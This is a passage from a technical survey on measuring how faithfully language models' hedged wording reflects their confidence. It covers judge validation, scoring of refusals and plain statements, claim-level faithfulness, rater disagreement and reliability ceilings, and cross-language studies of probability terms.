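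The problem should be smaller on questions about obscure people and films, where the judge can't tell whether the answer is right, and larger when a strong judge scores a weak model on common knowledge. The prompt may matter too. Yona and colleagues' prompt includes the question and asks how likely "you think" the claim is to be true, which encourages the judge to use what it knows, even though the next phrase tells it to rely only on the answer. The two-step prompt asks about assertiveness and leaves out the question, so the judge has less reason to consider the facts. But the judge can still recognize some false claims without the question, such as "The nearest planet to the sun is probably Mars".

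### What an adequate validation would contain

The sentences used to test a judge should come from the model under evaluation, and several people should rate each one. Among the checks on short answers, Yeh and colleagues' comes closest to this. They compared their judges with crowd workers' ratings of the sentences themselves. Gani and colleagues use their judge on reasoning steps but validated it on short factual answers, essays, comments and similar texts. A judge that scores "It was probably Paris" correctly may still misjudge "Wait, maybe I should check the dates", which is hesitant but makes no claim about the answer.

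The human raters and the LLM judge should also answer the same question about the same claim. If the score is meant to be a probability, the raters should see "Manet was born in Paris" next to the answer and say how likely the answer makes it sound. Naming the claim would remove the confusion over negative hedges. The test should include enough negative hedges, and enough answers that make two claims with different hedges, for the evaluator to report these cases separately.

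The evaluator should choose the judge and prompt on one set of sentences and report the results on another. The second set should include some hedges that aren't in the prompt, so that the evaluator can compare results on familiar and new phrases. The report should give the correlation, the average error on the original scale, and the scatter among sentences with the same hedge. It should also give these figures for a single human reader compared with the rest, because a typical error of 0.14 is hard to interpret unless we know how far one reader usually differs from the others.

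Checking whether the judge's own knowledge affects its scores takes little extra work. The evaluator writes pairs of identically worded answers, one true and one false, to questions the judge can answer correctly, and compares their scores. If the score differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.15, about 36 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 0.07 at the 5% significance level.

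The validation should use the same settings as the evaluation, including how many texts are in each prompt and what kinds of texts are grouped together. It also has to be repeated when the judge changes, which the evaluator may not control. For example, Liu and colleagues chose their prompt for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Gani and colleagues switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash because Google was retiring the older model.

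## How should refusals, plain statements and long answers be scored?

Even a scorer that matched human readers perfectly would need extra rules for answers that make no claim, contain no epistemic marker, or make twenty claims and hedge only one. Researchers handle these cases in different ways, and their choices can change a model's results even when its answers stay the same.

### Refusals

Under the judge prompt from Yona and colleagues, a refusal yields no claims and scores 1.0, but they leave refusals out of all their results. Tao and colleagues told raters to give refusals 0. In their evaluation, they count a refusal as zero confidence when they calculate AUROC (the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one), but leave it out of the calibration error.

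Suppose a model gives ten answers:

- four plain statements, each scored 0.9, of which three are right
- four hedged answers, each scored 0.6, of which two are right
- two refusals, which count as not right if they are kept

| Rule for refusals | Average expressed confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 1.0 and keep | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Score 0 and keep | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
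| Leave out | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.63 |

An evaluator who copied Yona and colleagues' prompt but forgot to remove the refusals would be using the rule in the top row, which Yona and colleagues do not use. The model would then seem to sound most confident when it fails to give a right answer. Tao and colleagues' rules would produce an AUROC of 0.78 for all ten answers and a calibration error of 0.125 for the eight that make a claim.

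How refusals are scored may also affect the real results. With a standard prompt, GPT-5-mini's AUROC was 0.76 on SimpleQA but only 0.54 and 0.57 on two easier datasets. If it refused more often on SimpleQA, part of its higher score would come from refusals rather than well-placed hedges.

Leaving refusals out has a different drawback. In Yona and colleagues' tests, models refused about 1% of questions under the standard prompt and 10% when told to hedge if unsure, so the two prompts are compared on slightly different questions. A model could also raise its score by refusing questions it would have handled badly.

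Refusals can also inflate intrinsic confidence. In their prompt for comparing repeated answers, Yona and colleagues specify that a refusal doesn't contradict any answer. Suppose a model answers "It was probably Paris", then names Paris in 5 of 20 new answers and refuses in the other 15. Its intrinsic confidence would be 1.0, which makes the hedge look unnecessary. If only answers naming Paris counted as support, its intrinsic confidence would be 0.25.

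Human ratings do not settle how refusals should be scored. Tao and colleagues required workers to give refusals a 0, but some gave them 100. The researchers treated this as a mistake and relied only on workers who consistently gave 0 to decide which of the other workers' ratings to accept. One sentence in their data uses "I cannot confirm" about the date of a performance and gives no date, yet its five ratings range from 25 to 45.

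It is clearer to give refusals no confidence score and report how often the model refuses alongside the results for its other answers. An answer such as "I don't know, but it may have been Paris" makes a claim, so it should still get a score.

### Plain statements

Yona and colleagues tested five models, and none hedged under the standard prompt. When almost every answer is a plain statement, the score assigned to plain statements largely determines the result. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with plain statements and gets 80 right. Its calibration error is 0.20 if a plain statement scores 1.0, 0.10 if it scores 0.9, and zero if it scores 0.8.

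Studies of when people rely on an answer give some evidence about the right value. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people in the United States 106 trivia questions about capital cities. Participants saw how an AI system's answer began, such as "I'm certain it's", but not the city it named, and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on 89.4% of answers with boosters, 86.3% of plain statements and 9.5% of answers with clear expressions of doubt. They relied on plain statements slightly more often than on answers beginning "Undoubtedly it's" (84%).

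These percentages measure how many participants relied on an answer, not the probability that readers would infer from its wording. Only 4% of participants relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's", but the 115-phrase lexicon gives "maybe" a probability of 0.45. People rely on an answer once it seems likely enough to be correct, so 86% of them could rely on an answer that each considers 75% likely to be correct. The study is good evidence that plain statements sound nearly as sure as those with boosters, but it doesn't show that plain statements should score 0.86.

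*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) found the same pattern in more languages, using a similar task with 45 bilingual speakers per language. Participants relied on plain statements even more than on boosters, though somewhat less in French and German than in English. In English they relied on boosters 66% of the time, compared with 89% in the earlier study. The overall level of reliance therefore seems to vary more between studies than the gap between plain statements and boosters does.

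*Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) left out plain statements because people so rarely override them, so it provides no reliance rate for them to compare. It did find that people relied less on the same moderately confident phrases, such as "I believe it's", when the system usually sounded very sure than when it usually sounded unsure. A plain statement might likewise sound surer among hedged answers than among emphatic ones, but the study did not test this.

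Direct ratings put plain statements a little below 1.0. In an example from Tao and colleagues' data, five people rated a plain statement between 70 and 85, averaging 78. A sentence beginning "I'm positive" averaged 90. Two sentences are weak evidence, but they suggest that 1.0 is too high for a plain statement. But one version of Tao and colleagues' trained scorer learned to give plain statements 1.0, because the models that wrote its training sentences had used them to express high confidence.

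The best confidence score for plain statements would come from asking readers to rate a sample of the model's own. Without such ratings, 0.9 is a reasonable default, and the evaluator should repeat the analysis with 0.8 and 1.0. If the ranking of two models changes, the evidence is too weak to conclude firmly which is better.

### One score per text, sentence or claim

Many evaluations avoid long answers altogether. Yona and colleagues and Tao and colleagues told models to answer in at most one sentence, as did Yeh and colleagues in 2026. But people often ask for more than a sentence, and a model might answer a question about Manet like this:

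"Édouard Manet was a French painter. He was born in Paris in 1832 and may have studied under Thomas Couture. He died in 1883."

The text makes five claims about Manet: his profession, birthplace, birth year, teacher and year of death. "May" applies only to the teacher. The table shows plausible scores of 0.9 for each plain claim and 0.5 for the one with "may".

| Unit | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
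| Whole text | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Sentence | 0.9, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Claim | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.82 |

The averages are almost the same, but only the claim scores show what the model expressed doubt about. The middle sentence's score of 0.7 is too low for the birthplace and too high for the teacher. A word-list scorer would do worse, giving the whole text about 0.5 because "may" is the only marker in the text.

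Averaging can also hide a hedge in the wrong place. Suppose the model's intrinsic confidence is 0.5 for the birth year and 0.9 for everything else, including the teacher. Its average intrinsic confidence is 0.82, the same as its average expressed confidence, so comparing the two averages suggests perfect faithfulness. Yona and colleagues' formula avoids this by finding the gap for each claim before averaging:

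faithfulness(R) = 1 − (1/n) Σ |dec(Aᵢ) − conf(Aᵢ)|

Here n is the number of claims in the response R, dec(Aᵢ) is the expressed confidence of claim i, and conf(Aᵢ) is its intrinsic confidence. The claims about the birth year and the teacher each have a gap of 0.4 between the two, so faithfulness is 1 − 0.8/5 = 0.84.

Even this formula can make errors look small in a long text. If the model added 15 routine facts with no gap, faithfulness would rise to 0.96, but the same two claims would still mislead the reader. Reporting the share of claims with a gap above, say, 0.2 would make these errors easier to see.

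Grouping answers by their average confidence can also hide doubtful claims. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) sorts responses into ten groups by the average intrinsic confidence of their claims, then gives each group equal weight so that the many high-confidence answers don't dominate the result. At least 98% of the paper's short answers contained a single claim, so averaging within a response made little difference. But the Manet text would go into the group for 0.8 to 0.9, and its uncertain birth year would never count as a low-confidence claim. Grouping claims instead of responses would solve this.

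Intrinsic confidence is also harder to estimate for long answers. If a model makes a claim about Couture in a biography of Manet, then writes 20 new biographies that don't mention Couture, none of them contradicts the claim, so the usual method would give it a confidence of 1.0. Asking the model a separate question about each claim is safer.

### Benchmarks that check each claim

*LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to biographies and other long texts. GPT-4o splits each text into claims and turns each claim into a short question, such as when a company was founded. If the model being tested expresses uncertainty about a detail in the long text and answers the short question about it wrongly, its uncertainty counts as justified.

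Open-ended requests make models hard to compare, because each model chooses which details to include. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UNCLE*, therefore list the facts that an answer must cover, such as a film's director, release date and running time. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Ask the model a short question about each fact five times. If it never answers correctly, the fact counts as unknown.
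2. Ask for a long answer that covers all the listed facts, and tell the model to express uncertainty about any it is unsure of.
3. Use GPT-4o to label each fact in the answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain.

In long answers, the ten models tested, all now several generations old, expressed uncertainty about at most 6% of their unknown facts. This percentage should be read alongside the share of known facts that a model states correctly, because a model could otherwise score well by expressing doubt about everything. Llama 3 8B came close to this in short answers after seeing ten pairs of example answers, expressing uncertainty about 92.1% of unknown facts but correctly stating only 13.9% of known ones.

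The two formats often gave different results for the same fact. Mistral 7B expressed uncertainty in only one format for roughly 15% of the facts, and in both formats for fewer than 1%. Results for short answers are therefore a poor guide to how a model will hedge in a biography.

These benchmarks record whether the model expresses uncertainty, but not how much. "He was probably born in 1832" and "I am not sure when he was born" can both count as uncertain, although only the first gives a year. The LoGU training data replaces false claims with statements like the second, which are refusals about a single detail. Measuring degrees of confidence in a long answer would require a judge that sees the full text when it scores each claim.

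### Disclaimers about the whole answer

The judge needs the full text partly because a hedge may be several sentences away from the claims it affects. A closing line such as "Some of these details may be wrong" should lower the score for every claim before it. In a response about Manet, "The dates may be wrong" should lower the scores for his birth and death years but not the score for his profession.

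A general disclaimer can make a text less faithful overall. Suppose the Manet text contained no "may", and the model's intrinsic confidence was again 0.5 for the birth year and 0.9 for the rest. If every claim scored 0.9, the average gap would be 0.4/5 = 0.08. If a closing disclaimer lowered every score to 0.8, the gap would shrink to 0.3 for the birth year but grow to 0.1 for the other four claims, so the average would rise to 0.14. A hedge on the birth year alone could remove the gap.

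The LoGU study gives no credit for broad statements such as "I am not sure about [a person]'s early life". That makes sense when testing whether a model identifies the specific details it doesn't know. It would be wrong when measuring expressed confidence, because the statement would probably make a reader trust any claims about the person's childhood less.

### Uncertainty without hedges

A model can also convey doubt by offering alternatives, as in "It was either Paris or Rouen", which scores 0.5 for each city. "Maybe it was Paris" might also get about 0.5 for Paris, but it leaves other cities possible, while the first answer almost rules them out. We could preserve this difference by adding a third claim, that Manet was born in one of the two cities, and scoring it at 0.9.

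Some phrases limit a claim without directly expressing doubt. When Yona and colleagues asked for hedged answers, one answer began "As of my last update" and then said when Mexico had last reached the World Cup quarter-finals. The prompt that Liu and Cohan used to extract markers excludes phrases that mention dates or historical records, so their method might treat this answer as a plain statement. For a question about the latest tournament, though, the phrase indicates that the answer may be out of date.

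A model that is unsure of the details can also give a less specific answer. Yona and colleagues told models to do this, but faithfulness hardly changed. It ranged from 0.51 to 0.54 across models and datasets, compared with 0.52 to 0.57 under the standard prompt. A model that always sounded sure would score 0.5.

A vaguer answer can still be faithful. If a model is unsure whether Manet was born in Paris or Rouen, it can plainly state "Manet was born in France", which gives less information than naming a city but sounds just as confident. That answer deserves a high score because both cities are in France and the model's intrinsic confidence in the country is also high.

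Under Tao and colleagues' grading prompt, "around 100k" counts as not attempted when the correct figure is 120k. An evaluator who treated every "not attempted" answer as a refusal would give this one a confidence of 0, even though it sounds fairly sure. Evaluators could avoid this by recording how specific an answer is separately from how confident it sounds.

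## How much do readers disagree, and what does that do to the ground truth?

Researchers usually treat the average of several people's ratings as the ground truth and count a confidence scorer's departures from it as errors. But people may rate "It was probably Paris" differently because one of them wasn't paying attention, because they understand "probably" differently, or because the sentence allows several readings. Removing careless ratings improves the ground truth, but removing the other differences hides how much an answer's meaning depends on who reads it.

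### Careless ratings, different readers and ambiguous texts

Having the same people rate the same texts twice helps tell these causes apart. The ratings below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 100.

| Reader | "It was probably Paris." | "As far as I know, it was Paris." |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60, then 62 | 55, then 85 |
| B | 80, then 79 | 90, then 60 |
| C | 15, then 95 | 70, then 5 |

Readers A and B disagree about "probably", but each gives nearly the same rating every time, so the difference between them is stable. Reader C's ratings vary widely for both answers, which suggests carelessness. A and B are consistent about "probably" but not about "As far as I know", so their inconsistency more likely comes from the text than from carelessness. The phrase could be a figure of speech or a real warning that the speaker may be wrong.

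Individuals are fairly consistent in the numbers they give to probability phrases, but different people give very different numbers. Jaffe-Katz, Budescu and Wallsten (1989), in *Timed magnitude comparisons of numerical and nonnumerical expressions of uncertainty*, summarise this result from the few early studies that could separate variation within a person from variation between people. One of those studies was Budescu and Wallsten (1985), *Consistency in interpretation of probabilistic phrases*.

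Later experiments measured a whole curve for each person and phrase, showing how well the phrase describes each probability. "Probably" might describe 0.7 perfectly, 0.6 fairly well and 0.3 not at all. In *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, participants judged which of two probabilities, shown as areas on spinners, a term described better. Their curves differed widely, but the differences were stable. Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, also found that curves differed substantially between people but stayed stable over time for each person. Because each curve covers a range of probabilities, even an attentive rater asked for one number has to choose among several that fit.

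People agree more on the order of probability phrases than on the number each phrase stands for. Jaffe-Katz and colleagues had 20 English speakers compare seven words, from "impossible" to "certain", in two sessions about nine days apart. Kendall's correlation, which is based on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order, averaged about 0.91 between one person's two rankings and was 0.80 to 0.83 between different people's. With seven words, 0.91 corresponds to one reversed pair out of 21, and 0.81 to two. A scorer can therefore match most readers' ordering even when it can't match all their numbers.

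A phrase's meaning also depends on what it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews studies in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event was more common or, among equally common events, more severe. Someone who assumes that French painters usually come from Paris might therefore give "It was probably Paris" a higher rating than "It was probably Rouen". A reader who doesn't assume this could disagree with those ratings even if both readers understood "probably" in the same way.

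### How Tao and colleagues filtered 50,000 ratings

Tao and colleagues collected five ratings for each of 10,000 sentences, which four language models had written at five requested levels of confidence. Each survey contained 100 of these sentences and five check items that doctoral students had already rated. The researchers rejected a worker's survey if the check ratings were too far from the students', a deliberately lenient test that about 90% passed. They then filtered the accepted ratings in four steps:

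1. They identified workers who consistently followed the instruction to give refusals 0.
2. For each requested level, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of these workers' ratings.
3. They kept a rating, from any worker, only if it was within one standard deviation of the mean for its sentence's level.
4. They kept sentences that still had at least three ratings, and averaged those ratings.

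This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, or about 26%, and 1,622 of the 10,000 sentences.

The researchers had good reason to distrust some of the ratings. Some workers broke the rule about refusals even after passing the check items, and careful workers might make mistakes when tired. The results for refusals suggest the problem was widespread. The workers who set the standard gave refusals 0 by definition, so the permitted range must have been very narrow. If each level made up about a fifth of the sentences, there were about 2,000 refusals. Only 11 of them kept three ratings, which would imply that roughly 9% of the ratings for refusals fell within the range.

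The filter compares each rating with the confidence level the generating model was asked to express. It does not use the other ratings of the same sentence or the worker's consistency. When asked for moderate confidence, one model produced some sentences with "I'm pretty sure" and others with "It seems that". Readers may find "I'm pretty sure" more confident, but the filter checks ratings of both kinds of sentence against the same range.

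Suppose the mean rating for the moderate level is 65 and the standard deviation is 12, so the filter keeps ratings from 53 to 77. The table shows the filter's effect on three invented sentences.

| Original ratings | Original average | Ratings kept | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 55, 62, 70, 90 | 63 | 55, 62, 70 | 62 |
| 35, 45, 54, 58, 60 | 50 | 54, 58, 60 | 57 |
| 30, 38, 45, 50, 52 | 43 | none | removed from the test |

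The filter barely changes the average rating of the sentence in the top row, but it cuts the standard deviation from about 17 to 6. If the readers who rated that sentence 40 and 90 were attentive, the filter has removed real disagreement. In the middle row, the filter moves the average seven points towards the requested level. In the bottom row, all five readers agree that the sentence sounds less than moderately confident, so the generating model probably missed its target, but the filter discards their ratings.

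The counts suggest that chance had more to do with which sentences survived the filter than how clear they were. Suppose every rating at a given level had the same chance of survival, regardless of the sentence. The numbers of surviving sentences would then imply chances of about 50% for moderate confidence, 34% for low, 21% for lowest, 16% for high and 9% for refusals. These average 26%, almost exactly the share of ratings that survived. If some sentences had been much clearer than others at the same level, their ratings would have tended to survive together, and more sentences would probably have kept three ratings.

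The filter also makes a scorer's error look smaller. Every remaining label is within one standard deviation of its level's mean, so in the example above, a program that only recognised the level and returned that mean would never be off by more than 12 points. The mapper trained on this dataset probably benefited further, because its training ratings seem to have passed through the same filter.

Its typical error of 7 points is also the distance from an average, whereas users are individual readers. For a given sentence, the two are related as follows:

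average of (score − rating)² = (score − average rating)² + variance of the ratings

If the score is 7 points from the readers' average and the readers' standard deviation is 15, the typical distance from an individual reader's rating is √(49 + 225), or about 17 points.

A better filter would check whether each worker rates consistently. Jaffe-Katz and colleagues replaced four of their original participants for contradicting themselves too often. This rule removes careless people without removing those who hold unusual opinions consistently. Tao and colleagues could have repeated a few sentences in each survey to check consistency. They could also have kept all the ratings from workers who followed the refusal rule and dropped everyone else's, though that might have left too few ratings.

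### The highest correlation a scorer can reach

Even without a filter, an average of three ratings is an imperfect answer key, because three other readers would have produced a different one. This limits how well any scorer can appear to do. Suppose T is the average rating that all possible readers would give a text. One reader's rating is then X = T + E, where E is that reader's departure from the average, whatever its cause. The reliability of a single rating is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between texts:

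ρ = var(T) / [var(T) + var(E)]

If the departures are independent, averaging the ratings of k readers divides var(E) by k, so the reliability of the average is:

ρₖ = var(T) / [var(T) + var(E)/k] = kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

A perfect scorer returns T for every text. Since E is unrelated to T, the covariance between T and the average rating X̄ is just var(T). The correlation is therefore:

corr(T, X̄) = var(T) / [sd(T) × sd(X̄)] = sd(T) / sd(X̄) = √ρₖ

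Suppose var(T) is 40 and var(E) is 60, so a single rating has a reliability of 40/100, or 0.4. Averaging three readers' ratings reduces the variance from their departures to 20 and raises reliability to 40/60, or 0.67. A perfect scorer's correlation with these averages would be √0.67, or 0.82.

| Readers per text | Reliability of the average | Perfect scorer's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
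| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

If a scorer has an observed correlation of 0.75 in the three-reader case, its estimated correlation with T is about 0.92, which is 0.75 divided by the ceiling of 0.82. One additional human reader would have a correlation of only about 0.52 with the average of the three (0.63 × 0.82), so matching a single reader is a low standard when readers disagree this much.

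Published agreement figures don't always reveal the ceiling. The average correlation of 0.7 between a single coder and the mean rating of Ghafouri and colleagues' 800 texts is one example, because the ceiling also depends on how many coders rated each text and whether the mean included the coder's own rating. If it did, and all coders were equally reliable, the correlation r satisfies:

r² = ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

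If three coders rated each text, r = 0.7 implies a single-rating reliability of only 0.24 and a ceiling of 0.69 on a judge's correlation with their ratings. If all 14 coders rated every text, the reliability would be 0.45 and the ceiling 0.96. The judge that Liu and colleagues tested on these texts reached a correlation of 0.68, which is almost at the ceiling for three coders but well below it for 14.

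Disagreement also sets a minimum for squared error. Even a perfect scorer has a mean squared error against the averages of var(E)/k, the variance among individual readers divided by the number of ratings per text. If individual readers have a standard deviation of 15 points, the minimum with three ratings per text is 225/3 = 75. The mapper's reported error of 50.68 is below this minimum, which would be possible on filtered ratings because the filter removes most of the spread.

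High reliability doesn't guarantee that the average rating is accurate. If an instruction or a sample rating pushes all the raters in the same direction, they agree more and the ceiling rises, but the labels become less accurate. A scorer that learned from the same raters could exceed the ceiling by reproducing habits that other readers don't share.

### Predicting a distribution of ratings

More raters would make the average more accurate, but it would still be a single number. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their averages represent varied readings poorly. They say either 30% or 70% could be reasonable for a sentence with "I believe", and suggest modelling a distribution instead. Single values are still common, though, as in Duan and colleagues' 115-phrase lexicon.

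In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) represent each phrase by a Beta distribution fitted to surveys, including one of radiologists. Yeh and colleagues later used similar distributions. For example, "maybe" could be Beta(2, 2), which is centred on 0.5 and falls away on both sides.

They also adapt expected calibration error to these distributions. The ordinary version puts an answer with "maybe" entirely in the group containing 0.5, while theirs divides the answer among all the groups according to how much of the distribution falls in each. With five groups of equal width, Beta(2, 2) puts about 30% of the answer in the middle group, 25% in each group next to it and 10% in each of the outer two.

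Scoring a hedge as a distribution instead of a fixed number can change a model's measured calibration error. Suppose a model attaches "maybe" to every answer, and half its answers are right. With a fixed score of 0.5, its calibration error is zero. With Beta(2, 2), and confidence scores sorted into many narrow groups, the error is the average distance between those scores and 0.5, which is about 0.19. The higher error makes sense if the distribution represents different readers, because someone who takes "maybe" as 0.8 will trust the model too much and someone who takes it as 0.2 will trust it too little. It makes less sense if every reader takes "maybe" to cover a broad range around 0.5, because then nobody is misled.

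Wang, Lam and colleagues want their distributions to capture both one person's range and the variation between people. The University of Illinois survey, which they suggest as a possible source, can't separate the two because it collects only one number per person. Its spread also includes any careless answers.

A scorer could learn to predict such a distribution for whole sentences, but that would take more ratings per sentence in the training data than predicting an average does. If ratings follow a bell curve, a standard deviation estimated from three ratings is typically off by about half, and one estimated from 20 ratings by about a sixth.

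An LLM judge already produces a distribution, because it gives a probability to each rating before choosing one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the mean of this distribution was more accurate than its most likely rating when judging text quality. But the spread of the distribution reflects the model's uncertainty about its answer, so an evaluator would have to check the spread against people's ratings before treating it as disagreement among readers.

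### When more than one rating is reasonable

A rater may find more than one option acceptable, which Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. If the rater can choose only one option, the rating doesn't show whether another was also acceptable. Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to select every option they consider reasonable, and they call the selected options a response set.

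Suppose 100 people must say whether an answer sounds confident, and they split 50 to 50. It could be that 50 accept only "yes" and 50 accept only "no", or that 35 accept only "yes", 35 accept only "no", and 30 accept both and choose at random. The forced choices are the same, but in the second case 65 people rather than 50 would accept a "yes" from a judge. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, unless the instructions specify what to do when several options fit, infinitely many patterns of acceptable answers could produce the same forced choices.

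This can make a good LLM judge score poorly. If a judge would accept both options for the same answers as people do, but always picks "no" where people usually pick "yes", measured agreement will be low even though both would accept the same options. Guerdan and colleagues found that models handle such cases differently. When judging whether summaries were fluent, some models would also have accepted the positive option in about 10% of the cases where they chose the negative one, and others in 53%.

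They tested the consequences on 11 rating tasks, such as judging toxicity, relevance and factual consistency, with nine commercial LLMs as judges. They selected the best judge by different measures of agreement with human raters, then checked how well it did a practical job, such as deciding which texts to block. Judges selected by forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected by response sets. In an earlier version of the experiment with eight models, the toxicity judge that ranked first by response sets ranked second to last by forced choices.

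The 31% is the largest gap Guerdan and colleagues found, and it depends partly on simulated data. The datasets contained only forced choices from people, so the researchers assumed that some people who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. They varied that share across the range they had measured in the LLMs. For toxicity, they also selected comments on which people had disagreed. The experiment shows that forced choices can lead to selecting a poor judge, but not how often this happens with real human response sets.

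Their remedies begin with better instructions, such as adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Where raters have already made forced choices, researchers can estimate the missing response sets from a small extra sample with both kinds of rating. In the experiment, this worked almost as well as having all the response sets.

The framework covers only separate options, not continuous scales such as 0 to 100. An evaluator could adapt it by asking readers for the lowest and highest ratings they consider reasonable. If three readers gave "I believe it was Paris" ranges of 60–80, 65–75 and 40–60, a score of 70 would be acceptable to two of them. The width of each range would show how vague the sentence is to that reader, and the differences between ranges would show how much readers disagree.

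## Do the same words signal the same confidence in other languages?

Readers who share a language already disagree about how likely "probably" means, and translation adds to the disagreement. The translated word may convey a different probability, and speakers of the other language may hedge more or less often out of habit. Much of the evidence about people comes from accounting and climate science, where organisations publish the same text in several languages.

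### Accountants reading English and German

International accounting standards use terms such as "probable" and "remote". Doupnik and Richter (2003), in *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions*, asked accountants in the United States and in German-speaking countries what probability each term conveyed. Some German speakers rated the English terms, some rated the German translations, and a few rated both. This allowed three comparisons:

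- Americans reading English and German speakers reading German gave significantly different averages for eight of 21 pairs of terms. The pairs included "assurance" and "not probable", but not "probable" and its usual translation, *wahrscheinlich*.
- When both groups read English, their averages differed for nine of 16 terms. The German speakers gave the lower number for seven of the nine.
- German speakers reading German gave more extreme numbers than German speakers reading English for four pairs. *So gut wie sicher*, the translation of "virtually certain", averaged 92%.

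Doupnik and Richter attribute the differences in how readers interpreted the English terms to culture, and conclude that culture has a more pervasive effect than translation. But the German speakers were reading a foreign language, and *Foreign language effect in accounting uncertainty expressions* (2023) reports that this changes how people interpret such terms. Doupnik and Richter also asked what range of probabilities each term covers. For "probable", the range averaged 22 points among German speakers reading English, 16 among Americans and 17 among German speakers reading *wahrscheinlich*. If culture had widened the range, it should have done so in German too, so unfamiliarity with English may explain some of the apparent effect of culture.

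### The climate panel's "likely" in Chinese

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, assigns a range of probabilities to each of seven terms and publishes its reports in six languages. In *Lost in translation?*, Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013) asked people in Britain and China what probability each term conveyed. They tested 194 psychology students, then 185 people in parks in London and Jinan. The table shows the median answers in China for the upper terms.

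| English term | Chinese term | IPCC's meaning | Students in China | Park visitors in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| virtually certain | *jīhū quèdìng* | over 99% | 86.5% | 80% |
| very likely | *hěn kěnéng* | over 90% | 70% | 70% |
| likely | *kěnéng* | over 66% | 50% | 50% |
| about as likely as not | *huòxǔ kěnéng* | 33–66% | 50% | 50% |

The Chinese report used *kěnéng* for "likely", but readers took it to mean even odds. Harris and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Chinese speakers used the word for probabilities from 20% to 95%. The report mistranslated "unlikely" with a term that means "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students gave it a probability of zero. The researchers used their own translation for the rest of the analysis.

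The Chinese students also disagreed more with one another. The middle half of their answers spanned 26 points on average, compared with 13 for the British students. Only 6% of the Chinese students put all seven terms in the IPCC's order, against 37% of the British students. Even among the 110 British students, only two gave numbers that fitted all seven IPCC definitions. In the park samples, though, the British answers varied more than the Chinese ones for the low-probability terms. One woman gave "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded positive to her.

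Harris and colleagues showed the terms without surrounding sentences, and they could not separate poor translation from cultural differences. The distinction matters little to someone using the Chinese text, because *kěnéng* conveys less confidence than the IPCC intended either way.

One solution is to print numbers beside the words. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to do this, for example by printing "60–85%" beside "likely". Fordham University reports that using both words and numbers increased agreement across countries and languages. A model's developer could adopt the same format, but an evaluator has to score the words the model used.

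### What GPT-4o wrote in five languages

Languages also differ in how often their speakers hedge. Rathi and colleagues summarise linguistic research in which English and French speakers mostly use moderate expressions such as "I'm pretty sure", while Japanese speakers routinely use weaker ones such as "I think" or "maybe". German and Mandarin speakers use strong expressions more often. These habits may depend more on the language than on the speaker. *An intercultural analysis of the use of hedging* compared Chinese and Anglophone academics, all writing in English, and found no significant difference in how often they used most categories of hedge.

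To see whether models follow these habits, Rathi and colleagues used 7,494 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects. For Japanese, they used an existing translation that people had checked. They machine-translated the questions into French, German and Mandarin. Each prompt contained ten example answers, five sure and five unsure, with phrases that crowd workers had supplied for that language. The researchers asked each question with three different sets of examples, which gave 22,482 answers per language from each model.

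Three people per language then rated the phrases in GPT-4o's answers on a scale of 1 to 7. The researchers counted 1–2 as weak, 3–5 as moderate and 6–7 as strong, and gave each phrase the category that most of its ratings fell into.

| Language | Agreement between raters (kappa) | Answers with a marker | Mix of markers | Strong answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.45 | 29% | 42% strong, 4% weak | 11% |
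| French | 0.44 | 89% | 9% weak | 16% |
| German | 0.38 | 55% | 53% strong | 15% |
| Japanese | 0.37 | 77% | 59% weak | 15% |
| Mandarin | 0.26 | 23% | 80% strong | 18% |

Markers were mostly weak in Japanese and mostly strong in Mandarin, which broadly matches the linguistic research. Answers with strong markers were wrong more often outside English, partly because GPT-4o was less accurate overall in the other languages, answering 76–78% of the questions correctly compared with 81% in English.

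These percentages are uncertain for several reasons. The models hedged because they were prompted to, so the percentages may be different in their ordinary answers. GPT-4o often left out the marker despite the instruction, and Rathi and colleagues excluded those answers, so the 80% for Mandarin describes less than a quarter of the answers. All three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B) date from 2024, and newer models may hedge differently.

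The low kappa for Mandarin doesn't necessarily mean that its raters agreed less often, because the correction for chance is larger when one category dominates. If the rated phrases had the same mix as the answers, which in Mandarin were 80% strong, 17% moderate and 3% weak, chance agreement would be about 67% for Mandarin and 47% for English. The reported kappas would imply that pairs of raters agreed on about 76% of the Mandarin phrases and 71% of the English ones. The actual mix of rated phrases could differ, because the researchers combined repeated phrases before people rated them.

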